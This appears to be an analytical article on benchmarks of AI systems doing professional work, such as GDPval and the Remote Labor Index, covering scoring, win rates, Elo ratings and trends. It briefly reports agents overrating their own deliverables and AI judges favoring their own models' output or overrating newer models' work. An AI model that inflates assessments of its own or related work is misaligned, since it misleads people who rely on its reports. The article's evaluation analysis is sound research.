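# Trends in AI completion of professional work, and what they imply for automating occupations

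## What counts as finished professional work, and how it is scored

Since 2024, researchers have built tests that give AI systems assignments people do for pay, such as writing a legal memo, forecasting sales or animating a product. The system receives written instructions and any files it needs, and returns work that a client could in principle use. Older tests mostly posed questions with short, known answers, whereas these require someone to judge whether the work is good enough, and the scores depend heavily on that judgment.

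Three of these tests come up often in arguments about automating office work. GDPval, from the AI company OpenAI, covers assignments from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects. APEX-Agents, from the hiring marketplace Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Forecasters have tried to use scores on such tests to predict when whole occupations will be automated, so the terms need exact definitions first.

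### Tasks, projects, jobs and occupations

The standard definitions of "job" and "occupation" come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Its *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. For example, the occupation of market analyst includes the jobs of individual market analysts at many companies.

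The U.S. Department of Labor maintains the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a catalogue of what each occupation involves, with data on 923 occupations. The department updates it mainly by surveying people who do the work. In release 31.0, O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if it has a relevance rating of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3 out of 5; the others are "supplemental". O*NET's *Market Research Analysts and Marketing Specialists* page lists 13 core tasks, and preparing reports of findings ranks first in importance. Presenting proposals at staff conferences and directing survey interviewers rank lower, and no report-writing test would cover them.

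An O*NET task is a duty that a worker performs repeatedly for different people, while a task in an AI test is a single assignment with a single brief. The two are easy to confuse when a test's designers describe its coverage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) matched its 220 public assignments to 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks it counted, or 14%. Even for those 208, a good result on one assignment is evidence about only one instance of the duty.

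A deliverable is the finished product of the work, such as a report, spreadsheet, drawing or program. A project is a whole commission with its own brief and price, and it may call for several deliverables. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that O*NET's categories fit projects poorly, so they used those of Upwork, a freelance marketplace. O*NET's categories describe the continuing responsibilities of long-term employees, and some, such as retrieving information from electronic sources, are so general that almost any project would seem to involve them.

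Much of a job also produces no deliverable. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 227 bankers and financial analysts, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their working time. Core professional activities took 47% of it, meetings 14%, other communication 13.5% and administration 10.5%. Learning and unproductive time made up the rest.

### Finishing the work and helping with it

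All three tests measure end-to-end completion, in which an AI system takes a brief and produces the deliverable without human help. This is different from how much a system helps a worker, since a system that fails most assignments alone can still be useful as an assistant.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how that can happen. Suppose a professional lets the model try first, reviews the result, and does the work from scratch if the result falls short. Let M be the model's time, R the time for review, H the time the professional would need alone, and w the probability that the model's output is good enough. The expected time is then

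M + R + (1 − w)H

and the arrangement saves time whenever w is greater than (M + R)/H. On GDPval's public tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed only about five. So the model breaks even when roughly 28% of its outputs are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues used the rate at which GPT-5 beat the professional, 39%, as their estimate of w, and got a speed-up of 1.12 times. That is a modest gain, and the calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that slips past the reviewer. But it comes from a model that fell short of the professional on most of the tasks.

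### One report, four kinds of score

Suppose a Danish maker of bicycle lights wants a 12-page report on the German market, with a spreadsheet that forecasts its sales there for five years. A professional analyst would need about 16 hours. An AI system returns both files. The report is clear, well organized and full of useful charts, but the spreadsheet counts online sales twice, which makes the forecast a fifth too high. The growth rate is also typed into each cell as a fixed number, so nobody can change the assumption and see a new result.

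The first way to score the work is to compare it with a professional's. The win rate is the share of blind comparisons in which graders judge the AI's deliverable better, and the win-or-tie rate adds those they judge equal. Suppose the professional's version has a correct forecast but runs to 12 dense pages with no charts. If two of three graders prefer the AI's version, perhaps because they never checked the formulas, the comparison counts as a win for the AI.

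In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation see the request, the reference files and the unlabeled deliverables, then rank the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts often disagreed about quality. Two experts grading the same output agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a win or a loss and the other a tie. The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that style could identify a model, and that xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

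Work that loses such a comparison may still be useful. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they thought the model's version was better than the professional's. A win doesn't prove that the model's work was good, because the professional's version may have been poor.

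A rubric is a grading checklist that avoids the comparison. The rubric score is the share of items that a deliverable satisfies. Suppose the rubric for the market report has ten items, including correct length, the main competitors, their prices, and the relevant regulations. If the AI's version meets all but the two about the spreadsheet, it scores 80%.

How good a score that 80% is depends on the criteria. In APEX-Agents, each task has between one and ten, about four on average, and the experts who wrote them included only things the work could not do without. Vidgen and colleagues therefore count a task as passed only if the output meets every criterion, so the market report fails. The best model in their first round met 39.5% of criteria on average but passed only 24.0% of tasks. An AI model checks the outputs, and it matched human experts on 98.5% of a sample of 747 judgments. This is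 good evidence that it can tell whether an output meets a criterion, but it doesn't show that the criteria capture everything a client cares about. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for their freelance projects and gave them up because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

The simplest test is whether a client or manager would accept the work without changes. The acceptance bar is the lowest quality that passes this test. A well-presented forecast with a wrong total falls below the bar, and a company that meant to show it to its bank would send it back.

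The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this kind of score, though trained evaluators stand in for the client. They read the brief, study the deliverable that the freelancer originally produced, and place the AI's version on a three-point scale:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's version, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would refuse it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
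3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's version.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3, by majority vote of three evaluators. The AI's version may have small flaws if the freelancer's version does too. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Much of the difference is probably due to how bad the AI deliverables were. Nearly all of them failed, often because of corrupt files or missing parts, so evaluators had little to disagree about. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

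The fourth kind of score, the time horizon, builds on the others. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, researchers need to know how long each task takes a human and whether each attempt by the model succeeded. The market report is a 16-hour task that counts as a success if judged by the blind comparison but as a failure if judged by the client.

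### How the three tests compare

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set the three designs side by side in February 2026. The table follows that comparison, by Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| Test | Number of tasks | Task source | Average human time | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 (220 public) | Devised by experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human deliverables |
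| Remote Labor Index | 240 (10 public) | Real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio work | 29 hours | Experts compare AI and human deliverables |
| APEX-Agents | 480 (all public) | Devised by experts in banking, consulting and law, and tuned to be hard for models | 2 hours | An AI model checks a rubric |

The human completion times are less reliable than they look. Freelancers reported their own hours for the Remote Labor Index, and a few very long projects pull up the average; the median is 11.5 hours. For GDPval's public set, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in one place and 9.49 hours in another, with a median of 5 hours. When Vidgen and colleagues had new experts carry out 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, the tasks took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70. These discrepancies don't change the order of the three tests by length,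 but the ratios between them could easily be far off.

The tests also differ in whether the AI has to pick out the relevant material itself. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the material each task needs. APEX-Agents puts each task in a simulated workplace with 166 files on average, many of them irrelevant, which is closer to office life. However, 422 of its 480 tasks require a written answer rather than a file, and some of those answers are a single number.

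In every test in the table, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, with no conversation in between. An analyst would have phoned the Danish company to ask what the forecast was for. Clear instructions also help the AI. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would suggest that professionals will delegate and check more of their work, but would not show that AI can do the whole job.

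Task selection can also make AI look less capable than it is. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI systems could already do many of its projects. That makes sense for a test meant to track future progress, but it means the automation rate understates how much of the freelance market AI could handle.

### What moves between two points on a trend line

Researchers usually measure trends with a frontier series, which records the best score any model has achieved up to each date. If models released in January, March and June score 10%, 8% and 15%, the series is 10%, 10%, 15%. Because the series can never fall, a lucky result stays in it until a model scores higher. In the first APEX-Agents results, the top model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by one percentage point, well within the margin of error. When models had eight attempts at each task and needed only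 one success, GPT-5.2 scored higher.

Ideally only the model would change from one point to the next, but other things change too, including the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, files, memory and repeated attempts. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds. Its automation rate was 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The first rate is about double the second, but the difference is only about two projects. On GDPval, a better prompt and changes to the scaffold raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points with no change to the model.

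Time limits and budgets matter for the same reason. The first models on the Remote Labor Index worked by default in sessions of at most an hour, on projects that took people 29 hours on average. No run used more than $30 of computing, and the average was $2.34. Brand and Burnham report that the developers later extended the time limit considerably and installed more of the software that the projects call for. These changes may account for part of any rise between the early and later scores. Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers, can also affect scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents use software tools, ran APEX-Agents tasks at each provider's default effort, whereas the public leaderboard uses the maximum effort and a newer set of tools. The study's scores therefore cannot go into the same series as the leaderboard's.

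The graders also vary. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI model compares deliverables from different AI systems. Because the comparison includes no human deliverables, the ranking cannot be converted into a win rate against professionals. Brand and Burnham could not find out how many people judged each deliverable for the official GDPval and Remote Labor Index results published after the original papers.

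A fixed set of tasks can become a different test as time passes. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the AI can search the web. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as though that period were still to come, but a model tested later can look up what happened.

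## Win rates against human professionals

On GDPval, the share of comparisons with professionals that OpenAI's models won or tied rose from about 12.5% for GPT-4o (released May 2024) to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 (released April 2026). Part of that rise came from ties, which became much more common. OpenAI did not report the figure in its next two major launches.

### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of U.S. GDP: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, information, retail trade, and wholesale trade. In each sector, they selected up to five occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o classified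 the tasks. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges, and workers in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Up to 40% of the work in a selected occupation can therefore be non-digital, and GDPval does not cover that work.

People from each occupation wrote its tasks. They had at least four years of experience, with an average of 14, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. For each task, an expert supplied a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable based on real work, which was then compared with the AI's output. In one example from Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn written steps and screenshots into a branded guide to managing reservations. People reviewed each task at least three times. The tasks exclude work that depends on conversation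 with other people, proprietary software or personal data.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the public set has 220, five per occupation. The public tasks are worth about $400 each on average at median wages, but half are worth less than $175. The original scores all come from the public set, so later models could be trained to do well on it.

For each public task, a model produced three deliverables, and three experts compared each one with the professional's, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but they would have agreed half the time if they had picked winners at random. Much of the disagreement averages out over 1,980 comparisons, so the overall rate is far steadier than any single verdict. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a professional's.

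### The scores, with and without ties

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest of the seven models in the first round, with experts judging 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Good presentation could therefore outweigh lower accuracy on this measure. The rates varied a good deal by occupation and file type.

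Patwardhan and colleagues report rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. These probably include ties, although the paper defines them as wins alone. The GPT-5 rate is much closer to the 38.8% that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives for wins and ties together than to the 35.5% it gives for clear wins. The table below therefore treats all four as win-or-tie rates. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), whose headline tables give only the combined rate. The share of ties is the combined rate minus clear wins.

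| Model | Released | Clear wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | – | – | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | – | – | 29.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | – | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | – | – | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% |
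| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | – | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 84.9% |

The combined rate of wins and ties rose by 32.1 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with more than half of the increase coming from ties (17.8 points, against 14.3 from clear wins). Experts judged about one in thirty comparisons a tie for GPT-5 and one in five for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Ties naturally become more common as a model's work gets closer to the professional's, but an increase this large could also reflect a change in OpenAI's instructions to graders.

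Some sources count only wins and others count wins and ties, so comparing their figures requires checking which rate each one uses. Epoch AI plots the win rate by default, with the combined rate as an option. The 70.9% that Fortune (2025) reported for GPT-5.2 includes ties.

The Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cost more than the standard ones and scored slightly lower, at 82.0% and 82.3%. OpenAI also reported rates of 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the July 2026 release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave a rating from Artificial Analysis instead of the human comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes no GDPval score among its results for professional work, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) confirmed in October that OpenAI had reported none.

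### Was progress linear?

Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's models had improved "roughly linearly over time". Their evidence was thin, because the four win rates fall on only three release dates (o3 and o4-mini came out together). The win rate rose by 26.5 percentage points in the roughly 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, or about 1.8 points a month.

The later models rose above that line. It would have reached 46% by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9%, and 84.9% around September 2027, about 17 months after GPT-5.5 did. Growth then slowed from about 8 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to 4 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and to about 1 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

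The extra ties don't fully explain the acceleration. Clear wins alone rose by about 3.5 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, roughly twice the earlier pace, so the linear claim doesn't fit the scores. But the test conditions changed along with the models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. Nobody has published a run that separates the effects of these changes from improvements in the models, so how fast the underlying models improved remains uncertain.

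### What parity means

A model is at parity with professionals when experts are as likely to prefer its deliverable as theirs. If each tie counts as half a win, parity is a score of 50%. If ties count in full, as they do in the headline figures, parity is higher. When a share t of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the combined rate is

(1 + t)/2

If ties count as wins, a model with GPT-5.2 Thinking's 21.1% tie rate needs a score of 60.6% to be at parity with professionals. GPT-5.2 Thinking was above parity, winning 49.8% of comparisons outright and losing 29.1%. OpenAI also gives a figure without ties, 61.0%, which is close to the result of splitting the ties evenly. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, which is below parity however ties are counted.

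The win rate measures the relative quality of a model's work on the assignments in the test, not how many of an occupation's duties the model can perform. Parity, a win rate of 50%, therefore doesn't mean that the model can do half of the job. If experts compared the work of two equally good professionals, they would prefer each one's work half the time, even though both can do the whole job.

A 50% win rate also doesn't show which assignments a manager could hand over. A model could score 50% by having an even chance of winning on every assignment, or by always winning on half of them and always losing on the rest. In the second case, a manager who knew which assignments the model wins could safely delegate those, but the other half of GDPval's assignments would remain, as would the meetings and non-digital work.

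Models well above parity on GDPval can also disappoint in a real workplace. In November 2026, OpenAI promised "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### What happens near 100%

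As the rate approaches 100%, it becomes less useful for telling strong models apart. GPT-5.5 is only 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4. If OpenAI kept the original design, with nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, the standard error of a rate near 84% is between 0.8 and 2.5 points. The lower figure applies if the nine comparisons on a task are independent, and the higher if they always agree. The difference between the two models could therefore be due to chance.

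Disagreement among the graders may also keep even a perfect model well below 100%. Suppose, to simplify, that there are no ties, that one deliverable is always truly better, and that each expert independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71

which makes e about 18%. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of its comparisons. The true limit is probably higher, because experts should disagree less about a model that is far ahead, and counting ties raises it further. Still, some of the flattening after GPT-5.4 may be due to the graders.

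Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their measure has no upper limit, because strong models could replace the professionals as the standard of comparison. The scores would then no longer compare models with professionals.

### GDPval-AA and Elo ratings

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, already compares models only with one another. Each model works on GDPval's tasks in a scaffold called Stirrup, which gives it a command line and a web browser. One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and loudspeaker goes. An AI judge then compares two models' work without knowing which model produced which.

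The results become Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate against that model is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. *GPT-5.4*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was about 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2 when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. With that lead, the judge should prefer Opus 4.6's deliverable to GPT-5.2's about 70% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−144/400)) is about 0.70. This figure is unrelated to GPT-5.2's 70.9% win-or-tie rate against professionals.

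In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of these three could easily be different. The 10-point gap between first and third place implies an expected win rate of just over 51%. Reasoning effort makes a bigger difference. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830 points at maximum effort and 1753 at a lower setting, so the judge should prefer the maximum-effort version 61% of the time.

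AI judges are cheap enough to compare dozens of models, and they can agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed among themselves. It agreed with experts less often on deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. Such a bias matters more for an Elo ranking than random error does, because it doesn't average out over many comparisons.

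### Why the ratings don't form one line

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would not change any expected win rate. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes the scale by assigning one model an arbitrary rating. In version 2.1, it sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Versions 1 and 2 had different anchors, so a rating of 1500 means something different in each version.

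Combining scores from the two versions into one series produces absurd results. In December 2025 an unofficial tracker, *GDPval Leaderboard* (2025), listed GPT-5.2 at 1474 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1206, apparently from version 1. On version 2, OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 at 1494 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962. A combined series would show OpenAI's models gaining only 20 points while their win-or-tie rate against professionals rose from 70.9% to 84.9%, and Google's newer model scoring 244 points below its older one.

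Scores also differ between versions 2 and 2.1. Claude Fable 5 scored 1760 on version 2. Artificial Analysis tested it on version 2.1 too, where it is not in the top 15, even though the fifteenth-place model scored only 1730.

A new judge or new tools can change the gaps between models' ratings. For example, a judge that gives more weight to correct sums and less to layout will widen some gaps and narrow others, and no single adjustment can undo that. One model rated in both versions would be enough to line up their ratings only if the anchor were all that differed.

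When win rates against humans are near their ceiling, ratings within one version can still show progress. On version 2, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, which gives it an expected win rate of 81% against the earlier model. If the judge is right, the improvement since April 2026 is large.

GPT-5.6 Sol's Elo rating does not give a reliable estimate of how often it would beat a professional. Such an estimate requires placing the professionals on the Elo scale, using a model that has both a rating and a win rate against them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both qualify, but the professionals' rating comes out at about 1190 using GPT-5.5 and about 840 using Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 wins or ties against professionals 84.9% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. By the Elo formula, these rates correspond to leads over the professionals of about 300 and 125 points, so GPT-5.5 should be about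 175 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On version 2 the gap is 531. A 175-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% of the time, while a 531-point gap implies 96%. Treating ties as wins distorts the 175-point estimate, but probably not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

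## Client acceptance of whole projects

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, but it finished only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects to a standard that a client would accept. The top score on the index has risen quickly, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. It is hard to say how much of that rise came from better models, because the newer ones also had far more time, money and software to work with.

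### From six projects to 38

Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents at the index's launch. The best, Butterfly Effect's general-purpose agent Manus, scored 2.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%.

These percentages represent small numbers of projects. According to the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, scores come only from the index's 230 private projects. But the published rates work out to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240. For example, 10 of 240 is 4.17%, while 10 of 230 would be 4.35%.

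Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these rates. The table below adds 95% Wilson intervals, which work better than the textbook formula when a rate is close to zero. For an agent that completes a share p of n projects, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 and n = 240. It shows roughly how far the true rate could lie from the measured one, given that 240 projects are only a sample of such work.

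| Agent | Round | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2–5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before July 2026 | 3.75% | 9 | 2.0–7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |

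Because the agents attempted the same projects, any two can be compared more precisely by looking only at the projects that just one of them completed. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to have completed any such project. Opus 4.6 completed four more projects than Manus. Even if it completed all six that Manus did, a four-to-nothing split between equally good agents would occur one time in eight, so the difference could be due to chance.

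The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is probably real. It is significant at the 5% level if Opus 4.8 completed at least five of the ten projects that Opus 4.6 completed, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from the published totals. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is significant no matter how many projects both completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, too few to say which is better.

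Counting projects also gives cheap and expensive ones the same weight. Freelancers had charged a total of $1,720 for the six projects that Manus completed, out of $143,991 for the whole set. Manus therefore automated 1.2% of the work by value, about half its rate by number of projects.

Some accounts, including Clark's *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had been able to score only 218 of the 240 projects before the U.S. government restricted access to the model. At 16.1%, Fable 5 completed 35 of those 218. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current figure of 15.8% fits 38 of 240, which suggests that evaluators later accepted three of the missing 22. Both figures describe the same model, so they shouldn't appear as separate points on a trend line.

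Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the July scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

### What changed besides the model

In the July round, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project instead of the original one-hour sessions. It also raised the budget from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text processed.

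The center also changed the software, running the Anthropic models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, each company's own coding agent, and adding a tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, such as Blender for 3D modeling and Audacity for audio, and could use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

Finally, a second agent criticized the drafts, because the center had found that agents overrated their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the client's brief. The first agent kept revising until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out. The center says this improved the results, but not by how much.

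These changes address some of the most common failures of the first agents. In 2025, evaluators marked 35.7% of deliverables as incomplete and 17.6% as corrupt, with some counted as both. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. A critic that opens the file would detect that, and an agent with hours left could fix it. The most frequent complaint was poor quality, at 45.6%, and more time and a critic may help less with that if the model lacks the skill.

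The rise from 4.17% to 8.3% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 could therefore come from the model, the new set-up or both. The center could separate the two effects by running Opus 4.6 under the new conditions, but it has not published such a result. Even the scores from before July may not all come from the same set-up, because the developers had already loosened the original limits by February.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is much cleaner, because both ran in Claude Code with the same applications, time limit and critic. Apart from the model, only the budget differed. The center gave Fable 5 a larger one so that it could finish most projects without reaching the cap. Most of the 18 additional projects are therefore probably due to a better model. This increase also exceeds the noise most clearly, so it is the main evidence for rapid improvement in the models.

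Where the improvement came from doesn't matter much to a client, who gets the model and the scaffold together when hiring an AI system. But it matters a great deal to anyone extrapolating the series, because some of these changes can't happen again. For example, the time limit went from about one hour to 24, and another increase of the same proportion would give the agent more than three weeks for each project.

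The larger budgets also make it less obvious that automation would save money. Freelancers completed half of the projects for $200 or less each. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable deliverables. The actual cost must have been lower, since most projects finished under the cap, but a client would also have to pay somebody to identify the acceptable deliverables.

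### The AI judge that overrated newer models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It used a leading AI model as a judge, which opened the agent's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the work of four older agents (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max), or about 32 of 960 deliverables. The center calibrated the judge by adjusting its threshold until it accepted about the same share of that work.

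The calibration failed on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, about 2.9 times the 6.25% that human evaluators accepted. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, about 2.3 times the humans' 8.33%. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

The center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. One project required a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The judge would have to inspect the 3D file in the right program to discover this, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software. Older models more often produced visibly bad work, so the judge had fewer chances to make this mistake.

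The judge's error grew as the models improved, which makes it especially harmful to a trend. The human evaluators' acceptance rate rose by four percentage points, from 3.3% for the four older agents to an average of 7.3% for the two newer models, while the judge's rose by 15 points. A constant overestimate of 10 points would have left the rise correct. Dividing all of the judge's scores by a constant would not fix the error, because the right constant was about 1 for the older agents and more than 2 for the newer models.

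Any trend that depends on an AI judge therefore needs new human checks as models improve. The judge's rankings are more reliable than its absolute scores, because it put the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This gives some support to GDPval-AA's ranking, but not to the size of the gaps in its Elo ratings. APEX-Agents may be less prone to judging errors, because its judge checks specific criteria and most of the answers are text. However, its judge's high agreement with experts was measured on the first models tested, and later models could make mistakes that are harder to see.

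Human evaluators could also become too generous as the work gets better. In the original study, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, which is long enough to notice a corrupt file but perhaps not a wrong dimension in an architectural plan. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success.

### Agents' Last Exam

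Another way to avoid the cost of human graders is to choose work that a program can check, as Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) did in Agents' Last Exam, a test led from the University of California, Berkeley. They asked more than 250 experts to contribute projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks span 55 fields and include laying out a circuit board, analyzing a genome and calculating legal fees.

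The need for automatic checking limits the work the test can include. It can include rebuilding an existing video game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original, but not designing a new one. AI judges score a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall verdict.

Each task gets a score from 0 to 1. Many tasks have a gate, a condition the work must meet to score above zero. If the gate for the Danish bicycle-light report were a correct sales total, the double-counted online sales would reduce its score to zero. The score on other tasks is the average of a checklist, and the same report would get 0.8 on the earlier ten-item rubric.

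Reports summarize these scores as either a pass rate or a mean score, often without specifying which. The pass rate counts only tasks that earn full credit, while the mean score includes partial credit and is usually much higher.

The June 2026 figures are pass rates. Sun and colleagues report 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code on 152 public tasks, with a five-hour limit per attempt. Snorkel AI, the data company that helped fund the test, put the best result at 26% in its launch post, *Agents’ Last Exam*. The pass rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group and none of the 38 in the hardest.

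In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% without naming the metric. That figure includes partial credit, since Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard gives Astra a mean score of 59.3% and a pass rate of 34.2%. The pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 34.2%, less than a third of the increase suggested by comparing June's pass rate with 59.3%. Both pass rates seem to use the same tasks. Although Snorkel AI's page lists 147 tasks, 34.2% matches 52 out of 152 and no whole number out of 147.

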